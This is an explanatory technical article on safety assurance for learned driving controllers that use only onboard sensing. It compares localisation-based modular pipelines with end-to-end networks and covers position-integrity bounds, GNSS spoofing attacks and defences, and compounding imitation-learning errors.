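# Safety assurance for learned driving controllers that use only onboard sensing

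## What does a driving controller without a localisation pipeline do?

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. In a self-driving car, most of what needs assuring is software. Older systems divide the driving among separate components, one of which works out exactly where the car is. Several companies now replace most of that chain with a neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions and may never receive or compute an exact position. Such a network is a learned driving controller, meaning that it learns its behaviour from recorded or simulated driving rather than following rules that engineers write. A controller that uses only onboard sensing relies on what the car itself measures, such as camera images, radar and lidar (laser ranging) returns, wheel speed and inertial readings.

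A left turn across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, is the easiest way to see what a controller without a localisation pipeline does and what it leaves out.

### One left turn, done twice

The older design is a modular pipeline, a chain of separate components for localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the pipeline's layers in roughly the order a vehicle uses them to make a turn.

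A localisation pipeline estimates a car's pose, which is its position and heading. A satellite receiver supplies a first position fix. This is good enough to identify the street but often not the lane, because a fix can be several metres out among tall buildings and a lane is only three or four metres wide. Between fixes, the software updates the estimate using wheel rotation and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rate of turn. Small errors add up, so the software corrects them using lidar. It compares the latest scan of kerbs, poles and walls with a stored record of the street, and searches for the pose at which the two line up best.

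The software needs the pose to use the HD map, a prebuilt map of lanes, signs and road edges that is accurate to centimetres. Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described how it made one. Staff manually drove sensor-equipped cars down each street, processed the lidar data into a map with lane lines, speed limits and traffic signals, and tested the result before sharing it with the fleet. At the junction, the software can use the pose and the map to look up which lane the car is in, which signal governs it, where the stop line is and what path a left turn should follow.

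If the car is at position *p* with heading θ, a map point *m* lies at R(−θ)(*m* − *p*) relative to the car, where R is a rotation. An error in the estimated position or heading therefore misplaces every stored stop line and kerb. Half a metre of error in *p* moves the whole junction by half a metre, and one degree of error in θ moves a lane edge thirty metres ahead about half a metre sideways. This is why builders of such systems put so much effort into bounding the position error.

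The map cannot include moving road users, so perception software has to detect the oncoming van and the pedestrian at the far kerb and estimate each one's position and speed. Prediction software then predicts their paths over the next several seconds. The planner looks for a trajectory that follows the mapped path and avoids both, and if it finds none, it holds the car back. The control layer turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

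Engineers can inspect each hand-over in this chain. If the car cuts the corner, they can usually tell from the log whether the pose was wrong, the map was stale or the planner produced a bad path. Nebot and Berrio Perez list easier debugging as one of the pipeline's advantages. The drawbacks they list are the cost of the sensors and of maps that need constant updating, the work of calibration, and the impossibility of writing a rule for every unusual event on the road.

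An end-to-end controller handles the same turn with a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and speed commands. The network combines recent camera images of the junction with the car's speed and steering angle and outputs the next action. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk he gave in June, Elluswamy (2026), the head of the carmaker's AI team, gave the example of seven five-megapixel cameras and thirty seconds of history, which amount to roughly two billion units of input for two units of output, the next steering value and the next acceleration. No intermediate step has to produce coordinates. The network has to infer the lane, the stop line and the path of the turn from the images, and it has no stored copy of the markings to use where the paint has worn away.

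Images alone don't tell the controller which way to go at a junction. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the same view fits a left turn, a right turn and driving straight on. In 2018, researchers dealt with this by feeding the network a command such as "turn left" along with the image, a method they named conditional imitation learning. A person or system outside the network has to issue that command at the right moment, which usually still requires a rough estimate of the vehicle's position.

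Elluswamy accepts all this because, he argues, a modular pipeline loses information when one module passes its output to the next. In his example of a large puddle, a rule against driving through puddles conflicts with a rule against entering the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on how far the car can see and whether anything is coming. A network that works from the whole scene can consider these factors together, while a planner that receives only a list of objects may lack the information it needs. Guan and colleagues accept much of this argument, but they note that when a jointly trained system fails, it can be hard to tell which part was responsible. They also note that training can reward shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own motion and neglecting what the cameras show.

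### Three designs under one name

Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. The looseness matters here, because three designs that share the name treat localisation very differently.

The narrowest kind of controller outputs driving commands directly. PilotNet, from 2016, learned from human demonstrations to turn a front-camera image into a steering command, and it steered a car on real roads. It used no pose, map or list of objects, so it needed no localisation. It also had no destination, since its input had no way to specify a left turn. A steering command is hard for other software to check, whereas a planned trajectory can be tested for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it.

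A jointly trained stack looks more like the old pipeline. UniAD, from 2023, has parts for detecting and tracking objects, mapping lanes, predicting motion, estimating which space is occupied, and planning. Training adjusts all of them to improve the final plan, but engineers can still inspect the intermediate outputs. Whether a jointly trained stack needs localisation depends on where it gets its map. UniAD maps the nearby lanes from its cameras as it drives, so it can plan the next few seconds without a pose on a prebuilt map. A similar network can take an HD map as an input, but it then needs an accurate pose to use the map.

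A mapless system drops the HD map but keeps a navigation route and coarse satellite positioning, much like a person driving with directions from a phone. The navigation software uses the position to determine, for example, that the left turn is at the next junction, and an error of five metres rarely changes that result. The network has to estimate from its sensors where the car is in its lane and where the turn should begin. A bad position fix can still send the car down the wrong street or make the turn instruction late, but it no longer shifts the kerb's estimated position relative to the car, as it could with an HD map.

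Only direct control without a route removes localisation entirely. Most road systems described as driving without localisation are mapless, and many are also jointly trained, since a car can run without an HD map while its network still outputs the lanes and vehicles it detects.

### Racing without a position

Sony AI, a research company within Sony, has built controllers that drive at a very high level without any position input. All of their results described here come from Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator for the PlayStation. An earlier Sony agent, GT Sophy, had already beaten the best human players, but while driving it needed exact track geometry and its opponents' exact positions, which a real car could get only with outside instruments or a localisation system.

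In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) present an agent that drives without that information. It receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and seventeen numbers that a car could measure or estimate on board: its velocity, acceleration and rate of rotation, the current steering, throttle and brake, and a short history of the steering. Ten times a second, it outputs a steering change of at most three degrees and a single value for throttle or brake.

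The training method is asymmetric actor-critic reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a network tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Here the reward is progress along the track, minus penalties for leaving it, touching walls and jerking the wheel. The actor is the network that drives. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action *a*:

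Q(*a*) ≈ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Training repeatedly moves the critic's estimates toward the rewards that actually follow, and the actor toward actions that the critic scores highly.

The actor and critic are asymmetric because the critic receives 177 points on the left edge, centre line and right edge of the track instead of the image. The points cover the next six seconds of road at the current speed. The simulator can give their positions relative to the car only because it has the car's exact pose on an exact model of the track. This is privileged information, meaning data available to the learner in training but not to the controller on the road. It helps because the camera cannot show the exit of a tight corner, while the critic has the exit's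 coordinates and can score the entry speed correctly. When Vasco and colleagues gave the critic images instead, the agents drove slower laps, and in one training run the agent learned nothing useful. After training, the actor drives without the critic.

Training used the car's exact position in the reward as well as in the critic, because the simulator measures progress by projecting that position onto the centre line.

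On each of three combinations of track and car, Vasco and colleagues compared 500 of the agent's laps with the records of more than 130,000 human players. The agent beat the fastest human in 94.0% of laps at Monza, 99.8% on a Tokyo expressway circuit and all of them at Spa, with lap times close to GT Sophy's. In these runs the simulator paused until each command arrived, which would not happen on a real road. When the researchers let it run in real time at Monza, the share fell to 69.3%.

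Those laps were solo, but Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) added traffic in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*. Their critic also received the positions, velocities and accelerations of up to fourteen nearby cars. The actor still received only camera images and onboard data. Its network included a recurrent memory, which carries information from one moment to the next, because opponents keep moving out of view. The agent started last on a grid of twenty and raced four laps against nineteen cars controlled by the game's built-in AI. A world champion of the game and an experienced amateur drove the same races against the same nineteen opponents, never against the agent, and Lee and colleagues compared the winning margins.

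In Tokyo, the agent's margin was larger than the humans' and GT Sophy's. At Spa, it matched GT Sophy and beat the humans. On the very fast Sarthe circuit, it beat the amateur and most of the champion's results, but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. A version of the agent without the memory could not overtake anyone.

Vasco and colleagues concluded that these agents were still localising, using distinctive features of the track to work out where they were. The researchers traced which pixels most influenced the steering and found tree lines and the horizon on the straights and kerbs in the corners. Each agent trained on a single circuit, so its network could have learned the layout. In effect, the map may be stored in network weights, which engineers cannot easily read, instead of in a file they can open. The pixel evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because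 it also picked out the rear-view mirror, yet agents that trained with the mirror blacked out were still faster than the best human.

The Monza agents' failures would be consistent with having memorised the track. They could not complete a lap at a time of day other than the one they had trained on, and could not drive at all with more than 6% noise on the onboard measurements. Vasco and colleagues were not trying to make the agents general, and Lee and colleagues also kept to one car per track and fixed weather, so these are limits of the experiments more than of the method. Even so, the lap times are evidence about known circuits and have little bearing on unfamiliar streets.

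In a smaller experiment, *End-to-End Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Mammadov, 2023) trained a network on lidar and speed readings from about 500 generated tracks, so that it could not rely on any one layout. The network then drove a real one-tenth-scale car without further adjustment. It mostly drove safely on a track it had not encountered before. It usually crashed where the lidar readings did not reveal which way the track turned, which a map would have shown.

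### Wayve, Tesla and Waymo

Road cars have to reach a particular address on streets that change. The three companies central to the argument have each kept a different amount of the old pipeline.

Wayve, a London company, describes its software in *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* as "mapless" and compatible with any set of sensors. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's February 2026 announcement of Wayve's funding describes a system that runs entirely on the vehicle's own computer and sensors, with no engineering for particular locations. The sensors vary by car. Driving Vision News (2026) reports on a ride in a Ford that had cameras all round, no lidar, and a front radar that Wayve was still phasing in. Although Wayve calls the software mapless, the network generates a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic and picks out safe paths, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With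 AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). The controller must also get a route from somewhere, since the cars take passengers to an address.

Tesla relies on cameras. In an earlier talk of the same title, in February 2026, Elluswamy listed the inputs as video from eight cameras, navigation instructions, the car's speed and steering state, and audio. In June he added maps. According to a profile published with the talks, he said the system uses no radar, lidar or HD maps, so the maps are presumably ordinary navigation maps. The network outputs steering and acceleration, which makes it direct control with a route. It can also output vehicle positions, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in words, which Tesla's engineers use for debugging. Elluswamy said in February that the car need not generate all of these while driving. This limits their value for safety, because an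 output can trigger a warning on the road only if the car generates it while driving.

Waymo has kept localisation. Electrek counts 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its newest cars, and Waymo tells passengers that the car locates itself precisely by matching live sensor data to detailed maps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the high-definition (HD) map a "prior", an input alongside the sensors that is especially useful in poor visibility. However, Waymo no longer uses the classical pipeline. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects and road layout, and also produces HD maps. A separate layer in the car checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

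Waymo presents this as a safety argument. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has more than enough driving experience for its view to merit consideration, but it published no measurements of the rejected systems alongside the claim. As Axios observed, the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start. In a Reuters report on Wayve carried by Claims Journal, Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, said he would not call either technology safer than the other. Deciding which is safer requires evidence beyond the architecture itself.

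### The terms of assurance

How much evidence a controller needs depends first on who is responsible for the driving. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, while driver assistance leaves a human to supervise, however much of the steering the software does. Tesla and Wayve are pursuing both. Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of its owner's manual, that the software does not make the car autonomous and needs a fully attentive driver. In June, Elluswamy described Tesla robotaxis that run unsupervised in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Wayve's driver-supervised cars are due from 2027, and its London robotaxi service began with a licensed operator on board, according to Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026). Evidence from a supervised car reflects how the person and the machine perform together, so it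 does not carry over unchanged to the machine alone.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. The Monza agent's ODD was in effect one circuit, one car and one time of day. An HD map limits the ODD to mapped roads, because a car that depends on the map cannot drive without it. A mapless controller will produce steering commands anywhere, so its developers have to define the limits themselves and find a way to keep the car within them.

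Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that a system meeting them is safe in real use. Suppose the requirement for the left turn is that the position error stays below twenty centimetres. Engineers can verify that with a more accurate reference instrument. Validation must establish whether twenty centimetres is enough with real oncoming drivers and a map that may be a week out of date. An end-to-end controller produces no pose estimate that engineers could check against such a requirement. They can set requirements for its behaviour instead, such as the smallest gap in oncoming traffic that the car may accept. If the network also outputs the vehicles it has detected, engineers can check those detections against reality, but correct detections prove little about the turn unless the steering depends on them.

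A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a modular car, the argument can follow the components, with one claim about the pose, another about detecting the van and another about the gap the planner accepts. In a network that goes from pixels to steering, most of those claims have no corresponding component, so the argument has to rely much more on how the whole car behaves.

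## What can be shown about safety when the car computes its position explicitly?

The claim about the pose has the longest history of any in a modular car's safety case. Aviation engineers worked out decades ago how to argue that a position is safe to use when nobody on board can check it, and researchers have since adapted the method to cars. A car cannot measure its own position error while it drives, because that would require knowing its true position. Its software can only calculate how large the error might be and stop relying on the position when that figure grows too large.

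### A bound and a limit

The alert limit is the largest position error that a manoeuvre can tolerate. With each position estimate, the software also calculates a protection level, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. The car may rely on its position estimate while the protection level is below the alert limit. If the protection level rises above the limit, the car has to slow down, hand over control or stop.

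Suppose the alert limit on a street is 0.29 m. At a protection level of 0.20 m the car drives, and at 0.50 m it stops, even if the true error is only 0.03 m. Needless stops reduce availability, the share of time in which the car may use its position. The dangerous case is a protection level of 0.20 m with a true error of 0.60 m, because the car drives on without warning. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines integrity risk as the probability that, during a given operation, the system offers the position as usable while the error exceeds the alert limit and no effective warning arrives within a set time, the time-to-alert.

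Accuracy is separate from integrity and describes typical performance, usually as the error that a system stays within 95% of the time. A receiver that is nearly always within five centimetres can therefore lack integrity if its rare large errors come without warning. Integrity is possible even when a receiver is often ten metres out, as long as its protection level always covers the error.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for positioning in road tunnels, adds a third state to the choice between driving and not driving. The car drives normally while the bound is within the limit, restricts its driving when the bound is too wide, and switches to a fallback when the bound is invalid. Losing integrity is easier to handle in an aircraft, because a pilot on an approach can often climb away and try again. A car has to stop somewhere, possibly in a live lane, just after its position has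 become unreliable.

### From a crash rate to centimetres

In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), then at Ford, derived a car's localisation requirements from how rarely localisation may fail and how much room a car has in its lane.

American roads saw 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016. Reid and colleagues aimed for roughly a hundredfold improvement, the level that US commercial aviation achieved between 2010 and 2015, which they rounded to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assumed that one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash and that the rest end in a lane departure or a minor collision. They then divided the permitted failures equally between the vehicle's hardware and its driving software:

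2 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻² × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸)

Localisation's limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, a tenth of the software's share, because its errors carry through into planning and control. At speeds between 10 and 85 miles per hour, that is 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Reid and colleagues chose the stricter limit, 10⁻⁸, which also matches the most demanding level of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard.

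The alert limit comes from geometry. The largest passenger vehicle in US road design is 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long, so in the middle of a straight 3.6 m freeway lane it has 0.75 m to spare on each side. A curve takes some of this away, because a rectangle fits less easily into a bent lane. If the lane has width *w* and its centre line has radius *r*, a box of length *y* fits inside it only if the box is no wider than

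*x* = √((*r* + *w*/2)² − (*y*/2)²) + *w*/2 − *r*

The lateral limit is half the difference between *x* and the car's width. Reid and colleagues allowed 1.5 m of error along a freeway, forwards or backwards, which makes the box 8.8 m long. On a curve of 150 m radius, *x* is then 3.54 m and the lateral limit is 0.72 m. For local streets they required the same limit lengthwise and sideways, because a car in a right-angle turn needs both equally, and that limit is 0.33 m.

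These limits have to cover heading errors too, because pointing slightly the wrong way moves the car's nose and tail sideways. As a rule of thumb, the lateral position error plus the car's length times the heading error (in radians) must stay within the limit. Allowing 1.5 degrees of heading error on freeways takes up 0.15 m and leaves 0.57 m for position error. Allowing half a degree on local streets leaves 0.29 m for position error.

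The last step converts the alert limit into a required precision. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the probability of an error larger than *k*σ is 2*Q*(*k*), where *Q*(*k*) is the area under one tail of the curve, beyond *k*σ. This probability equals 10⁻⁸ when *k* ≈ 5.73, so σ can be at most the alert limit divided by 5.73.

| Largest passenger vehicle | Freeway | Local street |
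|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 3.0 m |
| Tightest curve radius | 150 m | 20 m |
| Lateral limit, position and heading together | 0.72 m | 0.33 m |
| Lateral alert limit for position alone | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Largest standard deviation | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Accuracy needed 95% of the time | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |

A mid-size saloon has more room, with alert limits of 0.72 m and 0.44 m, but these are still far tighter than any in aviation. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) gives the horizontal alert limit for a fully automatic landing in zero visibility as 17 m, nearly sixty times the figure for a local street.

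Some of the inputs, such as the hundredfold improvement and the tenth given to localisation, are choices, but they have little effect on the permitted σ. If a regulator accepted ten times the risk, *k* would fall from 5.73 to about 5.33, and the permitted σ would grow by less than 8%. The geometry is more open to question, because it leaves all the spare room in the lane for error in the position estimate. If the steering keeps the car only within 20 cm of the lane's centre, the permitted position error shrinks by 20 cm.

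### Why real errors spoil the calculation

The risk figure has so little influence only because the tails of a Gaussian fall off extremely fast, and the tails of real positioning errors often don't. Suppose a lidar localiser's errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm, except that one estimate in a million comes from a bad match and has a standard deviation of 1 m. The overall standard deviation hardly changes, and a test drive would show nothing unusual. Yet the probability that the error exceeds 0.57 m is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly sixty times the permitted risk.

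Satellite positioning errors have heavy tails of this sort. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, write that the causes include errors in the satellites' broadcast orbits and clocks, and signals that reach the receiver by more than one path. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) describes a satellite in the European Galileo system whose ranging errors mostly stayed within 2 m but reached 26 m. Even if only half the errors were within 2 m, under a Gaussian fitted to that central half the chance of an error of 26 m or more would be about two in 10¹⁸.

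Engineers overbound the error distribution, which means they replace it with a wider one that never understates the chance of a large error. A Gaussian overbound needs a much larger σ to cover the tails, so the protection level grows and the car has to stop more often. Li and colleagues fitted the middle and the tails separately. Compared with older overbounds, this cut the average vertical protection level by 15% for symmetric errors and by 21 to 47% for lopsided ones.

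The units also don't match. The 10⁻⁸ is a risk per hour, while 5.73σ describes a single estimate, and Reid and colleagues recommend 200 estimates a second, or 720,000 an hour. Successive errors are very similar, so the hourly risk is far below 720,000 times the risk of one estimate, but it is higher than the simple calculation gives.

### A protection level on real roads

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels…*, show how a car can compute a protection level without assuming that every measurement is sound. Their software combines satellite ranges with inertial readings to get a position. It then works out how the position would change without each satellite, without each whole constellation (such as GPS), and without each pair of these. If leaving something out moves the position further than noise could explain, the software declares the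 protection level invalid. Otherwise it looks for the smallest protection level, PL, along each axis that satisfies

2*Q*((PL − *b*₀)/σ₀) + Σ *p*ₘ *Q*((PL − *T*ₘ − *b*ₘ)/σₘ) ≤ risk budget

The first term is the risk when nothing has failed, with *b*₀ as an allowance for steady bias. The sum runs over a list of possible faults. Each has an assumed probability *p*ₘ, and *T*ₘ is the largest shift in position that the test could have missed. During one drive, the list averaged about 170 entries at each second. The bound's reliability depends on how complete the list is. When Hu and colleagues left out faults that affect a whole constellation, the unlisted risk alone came to about 3,000 times the budget of 10⁻⁷, and the software could not issue a protection level.

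The method was tested on two drives in Hong Kong, on a fairly open 22 km route and in a dense district. Every valid protection level covered the true horizontal and vertical error, but the average horizontal protection level was 13 m on the open route and 26 m in the dense district. With an alert limit of 15 m, which suits undemanding road uses, the position was available 87.7% of the time on the open route and 20.8% in the dense district. Both averages are far above 0.57 m, which is why cars that depend on an HD map add lidar or camera matching.

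The results also show that a car's own estimate of σ can be far too small. On the open route, 79.2% of horizontal errors were more than three times the reported σ, whereas a Gaussian predicts 0.27%. The main cause was a steady offset of about 7 m north and 3 m east, probably from atmospheric delay. A σ calculated from random noise cannot account for an offset, which is why the formula includes a bias allowance.

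A perfect record on two drives is also weaker evidence than it seems. Errors persist for up to a couple of minutes, so Hu and colleagues estimate that their thousands of readings amount to between 9 and 44 independent samples, depending on the drive and the direction. If *n* independent samples contain no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*, a bound of 7% to 32% here. At the open route's rate of independent horizontal samples, showing a probability below 10⁻⁷ this way would take about fifty years of continuous driving without a failure. The claim therefore rests on the error model and the fault list. Yan and colleagues warn that if either is wrong, engineers can do the integrity calculation correctly and still learn little about the real operation.

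### How localisation fails, and what the monitors catch

Lost satellite signals are the easiest failure to catch, since the receiver can detect that it has no measurements. They are common, though. In the dense part of Hong Kong, the software used an average of 12 of the 35 or so satellites overhead, and it had no position for 15% of the drive. For highways, *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for driverless trucks that uses satellite positioning only to start up, because the correction service and the mobile coverage it needs dropped out too often.

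Reflected signals are harder to handle because, in a city, they can affect several satellites at once. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a direct one, so the satellite appears too far away. If several measurements are wrong, a monitor that removes the one that disagrees most with the others may discard a good one. Hu and colleagues tested their monitor by injecting faults. It immediately screened out sudden errors of 60 m and 80 m. Errors of differing size across the GPS satellites took six seconds to trigger an alert, although the protection level, which is the bound on position error, covered the actual error in the meantime. When one satellite's error grew by 2 m every second, the comparison of solutions never crossed its threshold. The protection level still covered the position error, but Hu and colleagues caution that one test does not establish this in general.

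An attacker can exploit that kind of slow growth by spoofing, which means broadcasting false satellite signals. If the false signals agree with each other, a check for disagreement among satellites will pass them. Newer signals carry cryptographic authentication, but most deployed autonomous vehicles have receivers too old to use it (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*).

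Combining satellite positioning with lidar gives only limited protection against false satellite signals. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called FusionRipper, in which a following vehicle shifts the target's satellite position sideways by about half a metre. The attacker waits until the target has physically drifted by more than about 0.3 m, then multiplies the false shift by about 1.2 every second. This can push the combined position estimate far enough to send the car off the road, and it worked against the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo driving system.

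Shen and colleagues propose a defence that compares the combined position with the car's place between the lane markings, which a camera measures independently. On recorded sensor data, it detected every attack with no false alarms, and it stopped the car within its lane. The defence needs lane markings, which most junctions lack, but only 15 of 1,813 simulated attacks reached their goal on unmarked stretches. Shen and colleagues did not consider an attacker who attacks the satellite receiver and the camera together.

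Other recent detectors make a similar comparison. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the movement implied by the satellite positions with the movement measured on board. Their method flagged the start of an attack within four readings on one real dataset, which contained only two such starts. Aldeen and colleagues use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to compare the manoeuvre the camera shows with the one the satellite track implies. It caught every false turn, but they excluded the slow sideways drift that FusionRipper uses.

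Lidar matching has a different weakness because it needs distinct features to match. In a smooth tunnel, the scan looks the same at every point along the tunnel. *LiLi* (2026) tested a wheeled robot in a curved 260 m tunnel, where a standard lidar and inertial system failed as soon as the robot entered. The paper's own method detected the direction in which lidar could not determine position, used wheel rotation for that direction only, and completed the route. On a featureless bridge, a variant tested in *GLIO2* (2026) treated each lidar match against a fixed map as an absolute position, and its typical error grew to 670 m. Another variant used lidar only to relate recent scans to one another, took absolute position from satellites, and stayed within about 4 m.

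Roads also change after they are mapped. In more than a million kilometres of testing, Cheng and colleagues found that roadworks and even mowing could interfere with matching scans to the map, especially on highways with few other landmarks. Their system matches solid shapes and road-surface markings separately, since most changes affect only one of them, and they update their maps daily. They treat simultaneous changes to both as rare and do not address them. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the reliable detection of every local change an open problem.

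The most dangerous failure may be a confident match to the wrong object, such as the next lamp post in a row of identical ones. *When to Trust the BIM* (2026) describes integrity monitors that researchers have built to catch such errors in robots, but notes that a monitor may detect a fault without being able to identify its cause. The software can then establish that the scan and the map disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Integrity monitoring is routine for satellite positioning, and the standards for mobile networks now include a framework for it, according to the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026). But as of 2024 there had been little work on it for camera-based navigation, according to *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024).

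### What a correct position leaves open

Even if all of this works and the car making the left turn has a valid protection level of 15 cm, its perception software may still have missed the pedestrian at the far kerb, or the gap before the oncoming van may be too short. In Reid and colleagues' budget, nine tenths of the driving software's permitted risk lies outside localisation, and a protection level does not cover that risk.

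An accurate pose can even make matters worse if the map is wrong. Imagine that a road crew moved the stop line yesterday. The car matches its scan to the unchanged buildings, finds its position to within 5 cm, and stops precisely where the line used to be. The position monitor raises no alarm, and it is right not to, because the position is correct. Reid and colleagues define their limits relative to the map, and add its surveying error like this:

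σ²(global) = σ²(relative to map) + σ²(map)

This handles a map that is a few centimetres out of place, but a lane repainted after the map was made can't be treated as a random error with a standard deviation. Reid, Neish and Manning therefore treat the correctness of the map's contents as needing its own requirement.

### What an assessor loses without a pose

A network that steers directly from pixels gives no position estimate whose error could be compared with 0.29 m. An assessor can still measure from outside how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, and a similar lane budget can apply to the network's steering. But that measurement does not show whether the network misjudged the lane's position or judged it correctly and steered badly.

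A direct controller also computes no running error bound for the car's position within its lane, where an error does the most harm. A mapless car still has its coarse satellite position, but Reid, Neish and Manning calculate that even telling one local road from another needs a lateral alert limit of 2.89 m. The satellite and inertial system in Hong Kong fell far short of this, with a protection level below 10 m only 3.5% of the time on the open route.

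The car also can't raise an alarm without a bound and a limit to compare it with. The lane-marking defence against FusionRipper works because the car has two independent estimates of the same quantity and can stop when they disagree. A car that steers directly from its cameras can drift towards the kerb without triggering an alarm, unless developers keep a map as a cross-check or add another independent measurement.

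## How do the failures of a learned controller differ from those of a modular pipeline?

In a modular pipeline, an error usually passes from one component to the next within a fraction of a second, whereas a small steering error by a learned controller can grow over the next minute because it takes the car into situations that the training data hardly covered. A learned controller can also take the right action for the wrong reason, and its driving then looks normal until that reason no longer leads to the right action.

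### Errors passed between modules

Suppose the car making the left turn approaches a red signal, and its perception software classifies the signal as green. The prediction and planning modules don't receive the image, so they can work exactly as designed and still send the car into the junction. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) uses a misclassified traffic light to illustrate how one module's error propagates through the rest.

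The loss of information that Elluswamy objects to happens even when every module works correctly. Kapse notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label for each object. A pedestrian watching the oncoming van and one looking at a phone produce the same box, though a human driver would treat them differently. Guan and colleagues add that engineers may tune perception software to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A detector that finds every parked car but misses the one cyclist who matters for the turn can still score well.

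An outdated map can do more harm when the car has no other source for the same information. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that an HD map spares perception software much of its work. Software that has always looked up stop lines in the map may therefore be unable to detect one on the road.

A modular car doesn't necessarily detect its own failures as they happen. If the planner receives no bounding box for a pedestrian, it won't brake for them. The advantage of a modular design is that engineers can later compare each module's recorded output with the video and find, for example, which module first reported a red light as green.

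### Small errors that grow

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly train an end-to-end controller first to imitate human drivers and then, through reinforcement learning, to handle rare and dangerous situations better. A well-known weakness of the imitation phase is that competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If the network steers slightly wrong, its next camera image looks a little less like the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. The controller's own driving thus causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it meets.

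A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each decision in familiar situations, and let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive. In the worst case, the controller never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step *t* spoils that decision and all the later ones. Adding up the possible costs gives

ε*T* + ε(*T* − 1) + … + ε = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

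which grows in proportion to ε*T*². If the controller recovers immediately, each mistake spoils one decision and the expected total is only ε*T*.

If ε = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, a controller that recovers immediately makes one bad decision on average. The upper bound, ε*T*², is 1,000, or every decision in the drive. The exact average for a controller that never recovers is lower, about 368, because it has a 37% chance of completing the drive without a mistake. That is still a few hundred times as many bad decisions for the same error rate per decision. A developer who measures only ε, on recordings of human driving, cannot tell which of the two outcomes to expect.

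Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the quadratic bound in 2010. A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The network first learns from human driving, then drives while a computer records the situations that arise. An expert supplies the correct action for each situation, including those caused by the network's own mistakes. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the process. This way, the network learns what to do when the car is already too close to the kerb.

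DAgger reduces the cost to the order of ε*T* only if two conditions hold. First, the network must achieve the error rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, which may be harder than those in human recordings. Second, the car must be able to recover from a mistake at a limited cost. It can do so if the mistake leaves it slightly off-centre, but not if the mistake puts it directly in front of the van.

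Letting a half-trained network drive in traffic is also difficult in practice, so developers can use a simulator or manufacture the missing examples. ChauffeurNet, an imitation-learning system described by Guan and colleagues, learned from artificially disturbed trajectories so that its training included recoveries. Reinforcement learning helps for a similar reason. The Gran Turismo agents learned from their own driving, which included plenty of mistakes.

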